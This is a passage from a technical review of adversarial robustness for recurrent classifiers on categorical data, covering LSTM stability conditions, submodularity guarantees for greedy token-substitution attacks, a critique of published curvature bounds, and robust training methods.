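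They prove that bounded inputs and weights keep F below 1, then give conditions under which the LSTM is stable over a number of steps. With ‖·‖ now standing for the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a matrix, the conditions are:

- input and output gates: ‖W_i‖ and ‖W_o‖ below 1 − F
- candidate: ‖W_g‖ at most (1 − F)/4
- forget gate: ‖W_f‖ below (1 − F)²

For F = 0.9, these limits are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.01. The forget gate has the strictest limit because its changes multiply the stored content. An LSTM that keeps information for a long time needs F close to 1, which makes all the limits stricter.

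Gates also saturate. A forget gate at 0.99 has a pre-activation of about 4.6 and a slope of 0.0099. A token that lowers the pre-activation by 9.2 reduces the gate to 0.01, a drop of 0.98, but a linear estimate from the gradient gives a drop of only 0.09. Gradient-based attacks may therefore miss tokens that erase the memory, most likely when the gate is closest to 1.

The tanh on the cell's output can hide this erasure for a while. If a cell's content falls from 10 to 3, its tanh falls only from almost exactly 1 to 0.995. The hidden state barely changes, but it would now take much less further erasure to change it.

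### Training for stability

After each training update, Miller and Hardt reduced any singular value of W that had reached 1 to keep simple recurrent networks stable. For LSTMs, they rescaled the rows of the weight matrices to meet the conditions above. They then compared these networks with unconstrained ones on music prediction, language modelling and labelling the words in travel queries.

Making the simple networks stable hurt their performance little or not at all. On one word-level language task, their perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) improved from 146.7 to 143.5. The stable LSTM matched the unconstrained one on music and nearly matched it on travel queries, but its perplexity on the language task rose from 95.7 to 113.2. Miller and Hardt tuned the training settings for the unconstrained networks and reused them for the stable ones, which may account for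 some of the gap.

They also found that unconstrained LSTM language models were stable in practice. On real text, different hidden states moved closer together over about 80 steps for a character-level model and 100 for a word-level one. None of these experiments included an attack, and an attacker can choose sequences unlike any in the data, so this result doesn't guarantee stability under attack.

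The product of norms is a crude way to bound a network's sensitivity. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, get a tighter bound for tanh networks by treating all the steps together. Between any two pre-activations, the average slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1. They express this as a quadratic inequality for each unit at each step, then use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find the smallest Lipschitz constant that the inequalities can prove. (Other certification methods enclose the activation curve between straight lines.)

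The method was tested on 100 networks trained to predict water levels in three connected tanks. For a single step, its upper bound on sensitivity was less than 1% above the greatest sensitivity that gradient ascent found. For long sequences of up to 100 steps, it was about 30% above. Ten million random tests gave a lower estimate than gradient ascent, and the gap grew with sequence length, so random testing can make a recurrent network look safer than it is. Adding the constraint that inputs lie between −1 and 1 tightened the bound by only 1.1% on average.

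These networks had continuous inputs, and training had kept ‖W‖ below 1. Even a tight Lipschitz constant accounts for changes in every direction, whereas an attacker who substitutes tokens can use only the directions between actual embeddings. The bound may therefore be much looser for token attacks.

Other researchers build stability into the architecture. Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the hidden state as changing continuously over time. In the notation of *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling* (2024), without its subscripts, the rate of change is

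dh/dt = A h + tanh(W h + U x + b)

The linear part A h makes the long-term behaviour easier to analyse, and the matrices A and W have a special form that helps keep it stable. Erichson and colleagues report, based on an analysis of second derivatives, that their network is more robust to input changes than other continuous-time recurrent networks. That analysis covers small changes around an input and may not apply to whole-token substitutions. The name "Lipschitz" can also mislead, because every tanh network with finite weights is Lipschitz over a sequence of fixed length, so what matters is the size of the constant.

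Stability conditions can also reduce robustness. *Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise* (2021) reports that networks trained without them were more robust to random input noise. This is consistent with the bounds, which only set an upper limit on sensitivity. A classifier's robustness also depends on its margin, so a constraint that halves the Lipschitz constant doesn't improve robustness if it also halves the margin.

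### Comparing activation functions in experiments

This section's direct evidence on activation functions and robustness comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained versions of one large convolutional network with different activations. Each was trained partly on images altered by a one-step gradient attack. The table shows some of the accuracies, with the size of the alteration measured on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

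| Test images | ReLU | ReLU capped at 6 | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.5% | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| One-step attack, size 2 | 74.6% | 71.8% | 63.7% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class, size 2 | 30.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class, size 4 | 8.0% | 13.7% | 6.6% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class, size 2 | 28.4% | 31.2% | 24.5% |

Across three attacks and four sizes, tanh did better than ReLU in only one of twelve cases. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that alternatives to ReLU could be an extra defence against attacks with repeated steps. The results for capped ReLU support this, since it beat ordinary ReLU in all eight such cases, but the results for tanh do not. Tanh also has a limited output range, so a limit alone can't explain the improvement. All of these attacks used gradients, so some of the gains could be due to gradient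 masking.

Xie and colleagues tested smoothness more directly by replacing ReLU with similar functions that have no kink, then training a ResNet-50 image classifier on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under attack rose from 33.0% with ReLU to 42.3% with the best replacement, z σ(z), and its accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. A version of ReLU that stays at zero for negative inputs but bends smoothly above zero reached 40.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on how the function treats negative inputs.

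In another test, they kept ReLU in the network and replaced its slope with a smooth one only when calculating gradients for training. Accuracy under attack rose to 34.5% when the smooth slope was used only to create the adversarial examples, 35.8% when it was used only to update the weights, and 36.9% when it was used for both. Unlike gradient masking, which weakens attacks by making gradients less useful, the better gradients helped training by producing stronger attacks to learn from and by improving the updates.

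The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where z σ(z) and another smooth function, ELU, gave worse results than ReLU. We can also learn little about saturation from the experiments, because all the replacements keep rising for large positive inputs. A function that is smooth in this sense can still have high curvature. One of the replacements, (1/10) log(1 + e^(10z)), has a second derivative of up to 2.5, more than three times the maximum for tanh.

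Applying these results to recurrent classifiers would be speculative, because a smooth gradient is a good guide for the many small steps of an image attack, while a token attack takes a few large ones. The intrusion-record experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Bao and colleagues don't provide a fair comparison, because they differed in time limits and training as well as in activation function. A fair test would tune each network separately, match their accuracy on unaltered inputs and include attacks that use only the networks' outputs. For simple sigmoid and tanh networks, it would also need to report the size of the weights, since any difference between the two must come from how training changed those weights.

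## When greedy attacks on recurrent networks are provably near-optimal

Greedy search found the best pair of changes in the three-token network, but that was a single example. In general, it comes close to the best attack if each change helps less once others are in place.

### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

As before, g(S) is the highest score of the wrong class that the attacker can reach using changes from the set S. The function g is submodular if, for all sets X and Y with X contained in Y, and every change c outside Y,

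g(X ∪ {c}) − g(X) ≥ g(Y ∪ {c}) − g(Y)

In words, adding c to the smaller set raises the wrong class's score at least as much as adding it to the larger one. Lei and colleagues also give an equivalent condition on pairs, which is easier to check: whatever the attacker has already changed, two further changes together never raise that score by more than the sum of what each would add alone.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if g is submodular and never falls as S grows, greedy search with K changes achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with K changes. The proof tracks the shortfall, which is the best possible score minus the score reached so far:

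1. Adding all K changes of the best attack to the current set would eliminate the shortfall.
2. By submodularity, the separate gains of those K changes add up to at least the shortfall, so one of them gains at least 1/K of it.
3. Greedy search picks a change at least as good as that one, so at most a fraction 1 − 1/K of the shortfall remains.
4. After K steps, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original shortfall remains, which is always less than 1/e ≈ 0.37.

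Few neural networks satisfy the definition exactly. The submodularity ratio, which Das and Kempe introduced in 2011, measures how far a function departs from it:

γ = min over S and A of [Σ_{a∈A} (g(S ∪ {a}) − g(S))] / [g(S ∪ A) − g(S)]

Here A is any set of up to K changes outside S that has a positive joint gain. The numerator is the sum of the separate gains, and the denominator is the joint gain. The two are equal when A contains a single change, so γ cannot exceed 1.

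If the ratio is γ, the best single change in step 2 closes at least γ/K of the shortfall, and the same argument gives a guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ). This is about 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1.

The guarantee covers how much greedy search raises the wrong class's score, but not whether the prediction changes. For example, if the best attack would raise that score by 2.0, greedy search on a submodular function is certain to raise it by at least about 1.26. If the prediction changes only after a rise of 1.5, the greedy attack may not change it.

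### How a saturated unit breaks the pattern

Suppose an attacker wants to make the output of a tanh unit as low as possible. The unit has a pre-activation of 3, and two token changes would each lower it by 2.

| Changes made | Pre-activation | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.995 | |
| Either one | 1 | 0.762 | 0.233 |
| Both | −1 | −0.762 | 1.757 |

One change moves the unit along the flat part of the curve, and the other then moves it through the steep part. Their separate gains add up to 0.467, so the ratio is 0.467/1.757 ≈ 0.27, and the greedy attack's guarantee falls below a quarter of the best gain.

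If these were the only two changes available, greedy search would find both. It fails when other changes look better at first. Suppose the score also depends on a second unit, where change C gains 0.30 and change D gains 0.25 regardless of the attacker's other changes. With a budget of two, greedy search picks C and then D, because each gains more than the 0.233 from either original change alone. Its total gain is 0.55, which is 31% of the 1.757 gained by making the original two changes together. Testing several changes together, as Lei and colleagues' gradient-guided search does, would help only if its shortlist included the right positions. It might leave them out because the slope of a tanh unit at 3 is only about 0.01, which makes their gradients small.

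A low γ weakens the guarantee, but greedy search can still find the best attack. In the earlier search example with three permitted replacements, the changes at positions 1 and 3 have the lowest ratio, so γ is about 0.59. Greedy search is then guaranteed to achieve only 45% of the optimum, yet it found the best pair.

The ratio also depends on the scale of the score. Greedy search makes the same choices under any increasing function of the score, because the candidates stay in the same order. The saturated unit has a ratio of 0.27 if we measure its output, but a ratio of 1 if we measure its pre-activation, since each change gains 2 and both together gain 4. A proof may therefore be possible on one scale and not on another, although the guarantee applies only to gains on the chosen scale.

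### A theorem for one hidden unit

Lei and colleagues proved that g is submodular for a recurrent network with one hidden unit and any number of time steps when the recurrent weight w and the output weight are positive and the activation function is non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never rises as its input rises. The score is the output weight times the last state, with no softmax.

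They call the result surprising, because the tokens act at different time steps and their effects are not separable. It holds for the following reasons:

1. With one unit, a replacement token matters only through the single number it adds to the pre-activation. Since the weights are positive, a larger number at any step can never lower the final score. Each position therefore has one best replacement whatever happens elsewhere, and the attacker only has to choose positions.
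2. A useful change at an early step s raises the state that reaches a later step t.
3. Because the activation is concave, a change at step t then has a smaller effect than it would have had alone.
4. The remaining steps are increasing and concave too, so they preserve this inequality up to the final score.

We can also express the argument with derivatives. Let v_s and v_t be the tokens' contributions to the pre-activations at steps s and t, and let F be the function that turns the pre-activation at step t into the final score. Then

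∂²(score)/∂v_s∂v_t = F″ · w · ∂h_{t−1}/∂v_s ≤ 0

since F″ is at most zero and the other factors are at least zero. The joint gain of two changes, minus the sum of their separate gains, is the integral of this mixed second derivative over both changes, so it cannot be positive.

The printed proof ends by treating a difference between two maxima as the maximum of a difference. These are not equal in general, but they are equal for a single unit by step 1, so the theorem still holds.

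A companion theorem covers a simplified convolutional classifier, which scores short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. Lei and colleagues assume that the windows do not overlap, the output weights are not negative and every replacement raises every filter's response. The argument works for one-word windows with one replacement per word. It extends to longer windows only if the attacker replaces a whole window as a single change, although the paper says the longer case is essentially the same. Suppose a filter's response is 3 on one two-word window and 0 on another, where each changed word adds 2. Changing one word in the second window leaves the maximum at 3, while changing both raises it to 4. The separate gains are zero and the joint gain is 1, so γ is zero. The convolutional classifier in their experiments used three-word windows.

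### Why ordinary networks rarely qualify

Sigmoid and tanh are concave only where the pre-activation is non-negative, and ReLU is convex. For a sigmoid or tanh unit, the theorem therefore requires every pre-activation to stay non-negative during the attack. Checking the original input is enough, because the attacker uses only changes that raise the pre-activations.

Some attacks meet the theorem's requirement of diminishing returns. Suppose a tanh detector raises an alarm when its final state exceeds 0.9, and the attacker wants to cause a false alarm. The final pre-activation is 0.5, and each of two possible changes would add 0.5 to it. Either change alone raises the final state from 0.46 to 0.76, and both together raise it to 0.91. Returns diminish because the joint gain of 0.44 is less than 0.60, the sum of the separate gains.

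But if the sign of the last state decides the prediction, as in the three-token network, the condition fails for every attack that changes the prediction. An attacker who wants a positive last state starts from a negative one, where tanh is convex and changes can reinforce each other. By symmetry, an attacker who wants a negative last state has the same problem.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on the direction of the attack. If raising the states has diminishing returns, lowering them has increasing returns. A two-class classifier can make mistakes in both directions, but unless the score is linear, the theorem can cover only one of them.

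The derivative argument extends to plain recurrent networks with many units, provided that the recurrent and output weights are non-negative, the activation is concave over the range the attack reaches, and the attacker can make each change independently without lowering any unit's pre-activation. Ordinary training produces weights of both signs, so the network would have to be specially constrained to keep them non-negative.

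Gates cause a further problem. An LSTM's hidden state is the output gate times the tanh of the cell state, so increases in the two factors reinforce each other. Suppose changing an early token raises the tanh of a cell from 0.1 to 0.9, and changing the last token raises the output gate from 0.5 to nearly 1. The hidden state starts at 0.05. The first change alone raises it to 0.45, the second alone to about 0.10, and both together to about 0.90. The separate gains add up to 0.45 and the joint gain is 0.85, so the ratio is about 0.53. This can happen even when no weight is negative and every pre-activation is in the concave range. The 512-unit LSTM that Lei and colleagues attacked is well outside the conditions of their theorem.

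### Bounding γ by curvature

*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* seeks a guarantee for unconstrained networks. Wang and colleagues object that forcing a classifier to be submodular restricts the choice of model and can reduce its accuracy. They instead ask how low γ can be for a classifier with a given curvature.

Recall that they describe the input as a list b of binary switches, one for each possible value at each position. Let b′ be the list after some changes, and let f be the score of the wrong class. Two numbers, m and M, limit the error of the first-order estimate:

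−(M/2) ‖b′ − b‖² ≤ f(b′) − f(b) − ∇f(b)·(b′ − b) ≤ −(m/2) ‖b′ − b‖²

M limits how far the true score can fall below the estimate. If m is positive, the true score always falls below the estimate by at least a certain amount, which makes f strongly concave. If m is negative, the score can also rise above the estimate, by up to |m|/2 times the squared distance. For binary switches, the squared distance is the number of switches that differ.

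The preprint gives a lower bound on γ for each case, where k is the number of changes and ‖∇f‖² is the sum of the squared gradient entries at the changed switches:

- for m > 0: γ ≥ m/M
- for m ≤ 0: γ ≥ 1/(2ψM), with ψ = 1 + k²|m|/(2‖∇f‖²)

Both bounds improve as M falls and as m rises. Combined with the guarantee 1 − e^(−γ), they imply that greedy search does better against a classifier with less curvature and a score that is closer to concave.

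For recurrent networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, m is negative. Write G₁ for the sum of the absolute gradient entries at the k changed switches and G₂ for the sum of their squares. The printed bounds are:

- tanh: γ ≥ k²G₁ / [4(2 + G₁)(2 + G₁ + G₂)]
- sigmoid: γ ≥ k²G₁ / [4(1 + G₁)(1 + G₁ + G₂)]

Wang and colleagues add a corollary for recurrent networks whose parameters are all positive. They argue that the activation is then strictly concave, m is positive, γ is at least 1 and the attack objective is submodular. The preprint states these results without proof.

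### Where the bounds fail

The printed tanh bound can exceed the largest possible value of γ. For ten changes with gradient entries of 0.1, G₁ is 1 and G₂ is 0.1, so the tanh bound is 100/(4 × 3 × 3.1) ≈ 2.69 and the sigmoid bound is 5.95. With the same gradient entries, the tanh bound passes 1 at seven changes and keeps growing. The true γ cannot rise as the budget grows, because the minimum then covers more sets.

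The factor k² is probably the cause. A tanh output can change by at most 2 and the first-order estimate by at most G₁, so the estimate's error is at most 2 + G₁. The bounds are consistent with dividing this limit by k²/2 to obtain M. But k changed switches have a squared distance of k, not k², and M must also cover inputs that differ in only one switch, so dividing by k² greatly underestimates the curvature. The printed bounds also have G₁ in the numerator, where substituting this M into the general formula gives G₂. Replacing G₁ with G₂ lowers the value for ten changes to 0.27, but the bound for twenty changes is still 1.19.

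The corollary for positive parameters does not follow from the general bound either. When m is positive, the bound is m/M, which is at most 1 because M is never smaller than m. It equals 1 only if the curvature is the same in every direction. Even a positive m is unlikely. If two tokens have the same effect on the network, replacing one with the other leaves the score unchanged and the first-order estimate exact, which is impossible when m is positive.

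Concavity alone is not enough for submodularity. Consider two switches and the score

f = b₁ + b₂ − 0.8(b₁ − b₂)² − 0.1(b₁² + b₂²)

This function is strongly concave, with m = 0.2 and M = 3.4. Turning on either switch alone gains 0.1 and turning on both gains 1.8, so the ratio is about 0.11. The squared difference penalises changing one switch without the other, which gives the function a positive mixed second derivative. A function is submodular if all its mixed second derivatives are zero or negative. In a plain network with positive weights, a concave activation ensures this for changes that raise the pre-activations. Wang and colleagues' conclusion is therefore correct for some networks, but for a different reason from the one they give.

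A more basic difficulty is that Wang and colleagues adapted a result by Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues about choosing features for a statistical model. In that problem, each chosen feature receives whatever weight improves the model most, including a small or negative one, whereas a token switch can only be on or off. The preprint nevertheless claims that adding a set T of changes always gains at least ‖∇f_T‖²/(2M), where ∇f_T holds the gradient entries for T. Suppose T contains one switch, which is off, and turning it on would lower a linear score by 1. With M = 1, the formula gives a minimum gain of 0.5, but the attacker can do no better than leave the switch off and gain nothing.

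We can derive a valid bound for on-off changes if the gradients are large compared with the curvature. Suppose that, whatever the attacker has already changed, the estimated gain of each remaining change is at least a, and that the estimate for n changes is wrong by at most βn/2. A single change then gains at least its estimate minus β/2, and n changes together gain at most the sum of their estimates plus nβ/2. If a exceeds β/2, it follows that

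γ ≥ (a − β/2) / (a + β/2)

With a = 1 and β = 0.2, γ is at least 0.82, and greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 56% of the best gain. For the saturated unit, a is about 0.02 and the general curvature limit for tanh gives a β of about 6, so the bound is useless. This is consistent with the example, where the gradients were small despite a large joint effect.

### OMPGS, a faster greedy search

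OMPGS, one of the searches compared with FEAT earlier, comes from the same work. The name is short for orthogonal matching pursuit-based greedy search. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a signal-processing method that approximates a signal by repeatedly adding the component that best matches the part still unexplained. In OMPGS, the gradient indicates which change to add next. Each round has four steps:

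1. Apply every possible subset of the changes chosen so far, and compute the gradient of the score with respect to all switches for each subset.
2. For each subset, shortlist the k′ unused switches with the largest gradient entries in size.
3. Run the classifier on each shortlisted change and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Compare the winners from all subsets and add the best one to the chosen set.

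With k′ = 4, the first three rounds test at most 4, 8 and 16 changes. A full greedy search on an intrusion record tests about 22,000 in its first round.

Wang and colleagues claim the same form of guarantee for OMPGS as for full greedy search, 1 − e^(−m/M) when m is positive, with a similar formula for other cases. The claim assumes that the gradient gives a lower bound on each change's gain, but the linear example contradicts this assumption. The shortlist also ignores the sign of the gradient, so a switch that is off can make the list because turning it on would sharply lower the score. Testing that change exactly will reject it, but it will have taken the place of a useful one.

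### Attacks on three LSTMs

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained three tanh LSTMs on each of their two datasets. One was a standard LSTM, one had only positive weights, and in the third they replaced every parameter below −1 with a random positive value. They intended this change to make the classifier less smooth without harming its accuracy.

The intrusion data contained 29,641 attack sequences from one day of security records on 242,467 devices. The classifier predicted whether the intruder's next action would be one of two especially dangerous ones or something else. The researchers trained it on 21,214 sequences, measured its accuracy on 7,427 and ran adversarial attacks on the other 1,000 by replacing actions. The health data covered 7,314 patients with 4 to 200 visits each and 4,130 possible diagnosis codes, and the task was to predict heart failure. The researchers trained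 on 5,679 patients, tested on 1,135 and attacked the records of the other 500 by adding or removing codes.

The table shows each model's accuracy and the average number of changes per attack. OMPGS used four candidates per step, and attacks had to reach a confidence of 0.5 in the wrong class. OMPGS succeeded on at least 98% of the records for every model.

| Data and model | Accuracy | Changes, full greedy | Changes, OMPGS |
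|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, standard | 0.960 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| Intrusion, positive weights | 0.887 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Intrusion, noisy | 0.967 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| Health, standard | 0.932 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| Health, positive weights | 0.930 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Health, noisy | 0.928 | 1.00 | 2.96 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the positive-weight model is easiest to attack because its attack objective is submodular. In the abstract of the version published at the KDD conference in August 2020, they also report that experiments validate the attackability conditions, their term for the limits on curvature.

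This experiment cannot test submodularity because full greedy search needed only one change for almost every record, and it finds such a change in its first round whatever the value of γ.

The OMPGS results mostly measure whether the shortlist chosen by gradient included a single change that would succeed. Against the standard model on intrusion data, it often did not, so the search needed an average of 1.71 changes where one would have been enough. Widening the shortlist from two candidates to ten reduced the average from 2.12 to 1.52. The gradient was much more reliable for finding successful changes against the positive-weight model, which is consistent with the idea that regular curvature makes attacks easier to find.

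Accuracy is a possible confounder on the intrusion data. The positive-weight model was 7 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, and a weaker classifier may be less confident in its predictions and therefore easier to change. This explanation fits the health records less well, because the two accuracies were almost equal there and OMPGS still needed fewer changes against the positive-weight model. Comparing the models' margins on the attacked records would help settle this, but the preprint doesn't include that comparison.

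The evidence from the noisy model is mixed. Wang and colleagues expected attacks on it to be harder to predict because its curvature is less regular. OMPGS needed more changes against it than against the standard model on health records, but fewer on intrusion data. They explain that the outcome depends more on the data when curvature isn't tightly limited. They may be right, but the explanation is hard to test because it fits either result. Full greedy search also had an odd result here, needing an average of 1.20 changes when the required confidence was 0.5 but 1.00 when it was 0.7, although any change that reaches 0.7 also reaches 0.5.

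Comparisons with other searches show that both parts of OMPGS matter. When the search drew four candidates at random instead of using the gradient, it succeeded against the standard health model only 14% of the time within the one-minute limit. When it used the gradient to shortlist candidates but picked among them at random, it succeeded on 97% of the records and needed 2.58 changes instead of 1.92. Wang and colleagues' version of the gradient-guided search from Lei and colleagues needed 4.26 changes, because it can make several at once even when one would be enough.

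### One set of changes for many records

Wang and colleagues also searched for a single set of attributes that would be useful against many records. They summed the records' attack objectives and ran OMPGS on the total. The submodularity ratio of this sum is at least the smallest ratio among its parts, so any guarantee that holds for every record also holds for the total.

The search selected 5 of 1,103 actions on the intrusion data and 7 of 4,130 diagnosis codes on the health data when attacking the positive-weight models. The researchers then compared these with a separate ranking of attributes by how much changing each one alone changed the classifier's output on average. Three of the 5 actions and 5 of the 7 codes were in the top half of the ranking, and 2 of the actions and 3 of the codes were in the top 12%.

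Wang and colleagues see this overlap as a sign that attacks can reveal which attributes matter for the task, and so leak information about the training data. The evidence is weak. About half of any selection would fall in the more sensitive half by chance. The overlap with the top 12% is larger than expected by chance, but it involves only five attributes in total.

### Two meanings of "smooth"

Wang and colleagues find that smoother classifiers are more attackable. The usual view that smoother classifiers are safer relies on a different meaning of "smooth".

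A low Lipschitz constant limits the damage an attack can do, whatever search the attacker uses. Low curvature makes the best attack easier to find, because gradients predict the effect of each change more accurately and changes cannot reinforce each other as strongly.

The two properties can vary independently. A score that adds up a fixed weight for each token has no curvature, so γ is 1 and greedy search always finds the best attack, whatever the size of the weights. If the correct class leads by 4, the attacker needs one change when each can reduce the lead by 5, but at least forty when each can reduce it by only 0.1. Similarly, dividing the saturated unit's output by ten reduces its Lipschitz constant tenfold but leaves γ at 0.27.

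The LSTM results fit this distinction. OMPGS found attacks on the positive-weight models more easily, but on all the models, full greedy search altered the prediction for almost every record with a single change, so the standard models were no safer by that measure.

Adding curvature to a classifier is therefore a poor defence. Like gradient masking, it may delay an attacker who depends on gradients or greedy search, but the harmful changes still exist. It also makes the classifier harder for its developers to test, because a greedy search that finds no harmful changes is then weak evidence of safety.

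For a submodular attack objective, the same search is much more informative. If greedy search with K changes raises the wrong class's score by G, no attack with K changes can raise it by more than G/0.63, or about 1.58G. If the correct class's lead is too large for that increase to overturn, the prediction is safe from attacks with K changes. For a general γ, the limit is G/(1 − e^(−γ)), which is about 2.5G when γ is 0.5 and 10.5G when γ is 0.1. In a separate paper from their work on FEAT, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) claim that greedy exploration can certify the robustness of any measurable classifier that meets a mild smoothness condition. Certifying a prediction with the limit above requires a valid lower bound on γ, which the sigmoid and tanh formulas in the 2020 preprint do not provide.

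## Sources of risk on categorical inputs and training that reduces it

A limit on what K changes can do to one record doesn't tell a developer how often a classifier will fail across all the records it meets. Adversarial risk measures this. It is the expected error when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input:

R_K = E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ K of 1{prediction on x′ ≠ y} ]

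E is the average over random inputs x with their correct classes y, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. When K = 0, this is the ordinary error rate. For larger K, it also counts every input that the classifier gets right but would get wrong after some allowed change.

The second part of the risk can be large. In *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022), a bidirectional LSTM that classified film reviews misclassified 15.5% of unaltered reviews and 94.9% after a search over synonyms. Reviews it had originally classified correctly account for at least 79 percentage points of the second figure. The true risk may be higher, because the search may have missed some successful attacks.

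The formula keeps the original label y even if the change alters the correct answer. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) instead counts an altered input as an error only if the prediction is wrong for that altered input. The two definitions agree as long as changes preserve the meaning. If the attacker may replace "good" with "bad", a classifier that rightly changes its prediction is wrong under the first definition but right under the second.

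Risk also depends on which inputs x′ the attacker can reach. *AdvCat* (2022) points out that most work on measuring robustness assumes these inputs fill a smooth ball around the original input x, which is not true of categorical data. The sequences within K token changes of x are separate points, and a classifier can be right almost everywhere between them but still misclassify one.

### What raises the risk

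A classifier may resist attacks on its training records but not on new ones. Information theory can limit this gap by measuring how much the trained model reveals about the particular records it learned from. For any error measure between 0 and 1, which includes the worst-case error above, a standard bound is

E[R_K] ≤ E[R̂_K] + √(2 · CMI / n)

R̂_K is the adversarial risk on the n training records, and both averages are over the random choice of those records. CMI (conditional mutual information) is defined using n pairs of records, with a coin toss for each pair deciding which record is used for training. It measures how much information the trained model gives about the tosses once the pairs are known. If every toss can be recovered from the model, the last term is about 1.18 and the bound is useless, since risk can't exceed 1. If CMI is 1% of that maximum, the term falls to about 0.12.

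The first term depends on the classifier's behaviour on individual records. Let m(x) be its margin on a training record x, and let Δ_K(x) be the most that K token changes can reduce that margin. Apart from exact ties, R̂_K is the share of training records with m(x) below Δ_K(x). Risk is therefore high if margins are small, if single tokens have large effects, or if several changes reinforce each other.

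*Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) uses conditional mutual information to bound the adversarial risk of classifiers that give an input several labels at once. Its limit on the training risk combines the error on unaltered records with the quantity

C = max over b of ‖Σ_j b_j y_j w_j‖

where w_j is the weight vector for label j, y_j is the label's value, and each b_j is 0 or 1. C is large if the vectors y_j w_j point in similar directions, because one change to the input can then damage many labels. This analysis covers continuous changes of limited length, not token substitutions.

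*Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han et al., 2022) uses an information-theoretic risk analysis to identify what makes a classifier vulnerable on categorical inputs. It reports that experiments with deep networks on safety-critical data confirm the influence of the main factors. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han et al., 2024), written by a group that includes four of the same five researchers, names the classifier's sensitivity to each feature and its decision boundary as two such factors. These correspond roughly to Δ_K and m.

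An upper bound on adversarial risk is limited evidence about what causes that risk. If all the terms in the bound are small, the risk must be low, but a classifier with a large term may still be robust, just as a network with a large Lipschitz constant may be.

### A greedy assessment is an estimate

To calculate R_K exactly, we would have to solve the attack problem for every record. Bao and colleagues instead propose the greedy certification mentioned earlier, which requires the classifier to be measurable and mildly smooth. Measurability lets us assign a probability to the classifier's errors, and any ordinary neural network is measurable.

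The smoothness constraint is more demanding because a guarantee for greedy search requires a limit on how strongly changes can reinforce each other. The curvature limits of sigmoid and tanh can be far too loose for this, as in the example of the saturated unit.

For a trained LSTM, the greedy assessment is therefore best treated as an estimate. Every change it makes to a prediction is a real attack, so the share of records it breaks is a proven lower limit on the risk for the records tested, but a record may still be vulnerable if the search fails.

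A valid lower bound on the submodularity ratio γ would also make it possible to prove that some records are safe. Suppose greedy search breaks 30% of the test records, and for another 50% the correct class leads by more than any attack could gain under this bound. The remaining 20% are undecided, so between 30% and 50% of the records are vulnerable. Without the bound, only the 30% minimum is proven. Positive weights can provide such a bound for some plain recurrent networks, but not for LSTMs in general.

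### Measuring sensitivity without an attack

Zhou and colleagues' measure, Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG), assesses the two factors they identify, sensitivity and the decision boundary, without searching for or running an attack. Its name refers to two standard ways of averaging gradients. An integrated gradient is the average gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, multiplied by the difference between the two inputs. A smoothed gradient is the average gradient over many randomly shifted copies of the input.

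The three-token network shows why an average slope can be more informative than a single gradient. When c replaces the final a in "a b a", the gradient at the original input predicts a change of −0.37 in the last state. The average slope along the path from a to c is 0.68, which gives the correct change of −1.49. If we instead shift the last embedding at random by up to 2.2 in either direction, the average slope is 0.36, about twice the slope at the original input. Unlike the single gradient, both averages include the steep part of the tanh curve.

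For the same reason, averaged gradients are harder to mask. If the classifier outputs tanh(20 h_3), the gradient at the original input is almost zero, but an integrated gradient from a to c still equals the full change in output, −2. A training method that penalises only the gradient at the original input could reward saturation without making the classifier safer.

Zhou and colleagues use IGSG as a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, to suppress the classifier's sensitivity to individual features. The general form of such an objective is

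minimise J(x, y; θ) + λ S(x; θ)

where J is the usual loss, θ stands for the network's weights, S measures sensitivity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs no inner search for an attack. It does have to differentiate through the gradients in S, which adds to the cost, but the number of gradients to average need not grow with the vocabulary or the attacker's budget.

Zhou and colleagues report average gains in adversarial accuracy of about 0.4% to 12.2% over the best existing robust training methods. The advantage was clearest on high-dimensional data. A gain near 0.4% is small enough that different test attacks might reverse it.

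The abstract focuses on tabular data and does not mention recurrent models, so these gains are not evidence about LSTMs. A penalty that works for table columns, which each have a fixed meaning, may work less well for sequences, where a token's effect depends on its position and the tokens around it.

### Training as a game between two optimisers

Adversarial training attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to resist. The objective is

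min over θ of E[ max over allowed x′ of J(x′, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation searches for a change to a training example that raises the loss. The outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example. Training repeats both steps for each batch because an update that protects the classifier against one attack may leave it vulnerable to another.

The inner search is the difficult part for tokens. Trying all 22,040 single substitutions for each intrusion record would multiply the computation needed for training by thousands. Faster methods approximate the search using either real tokens, mixtures of tokens or arbitrary points in the embedding space.

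### Shifting the embeddings

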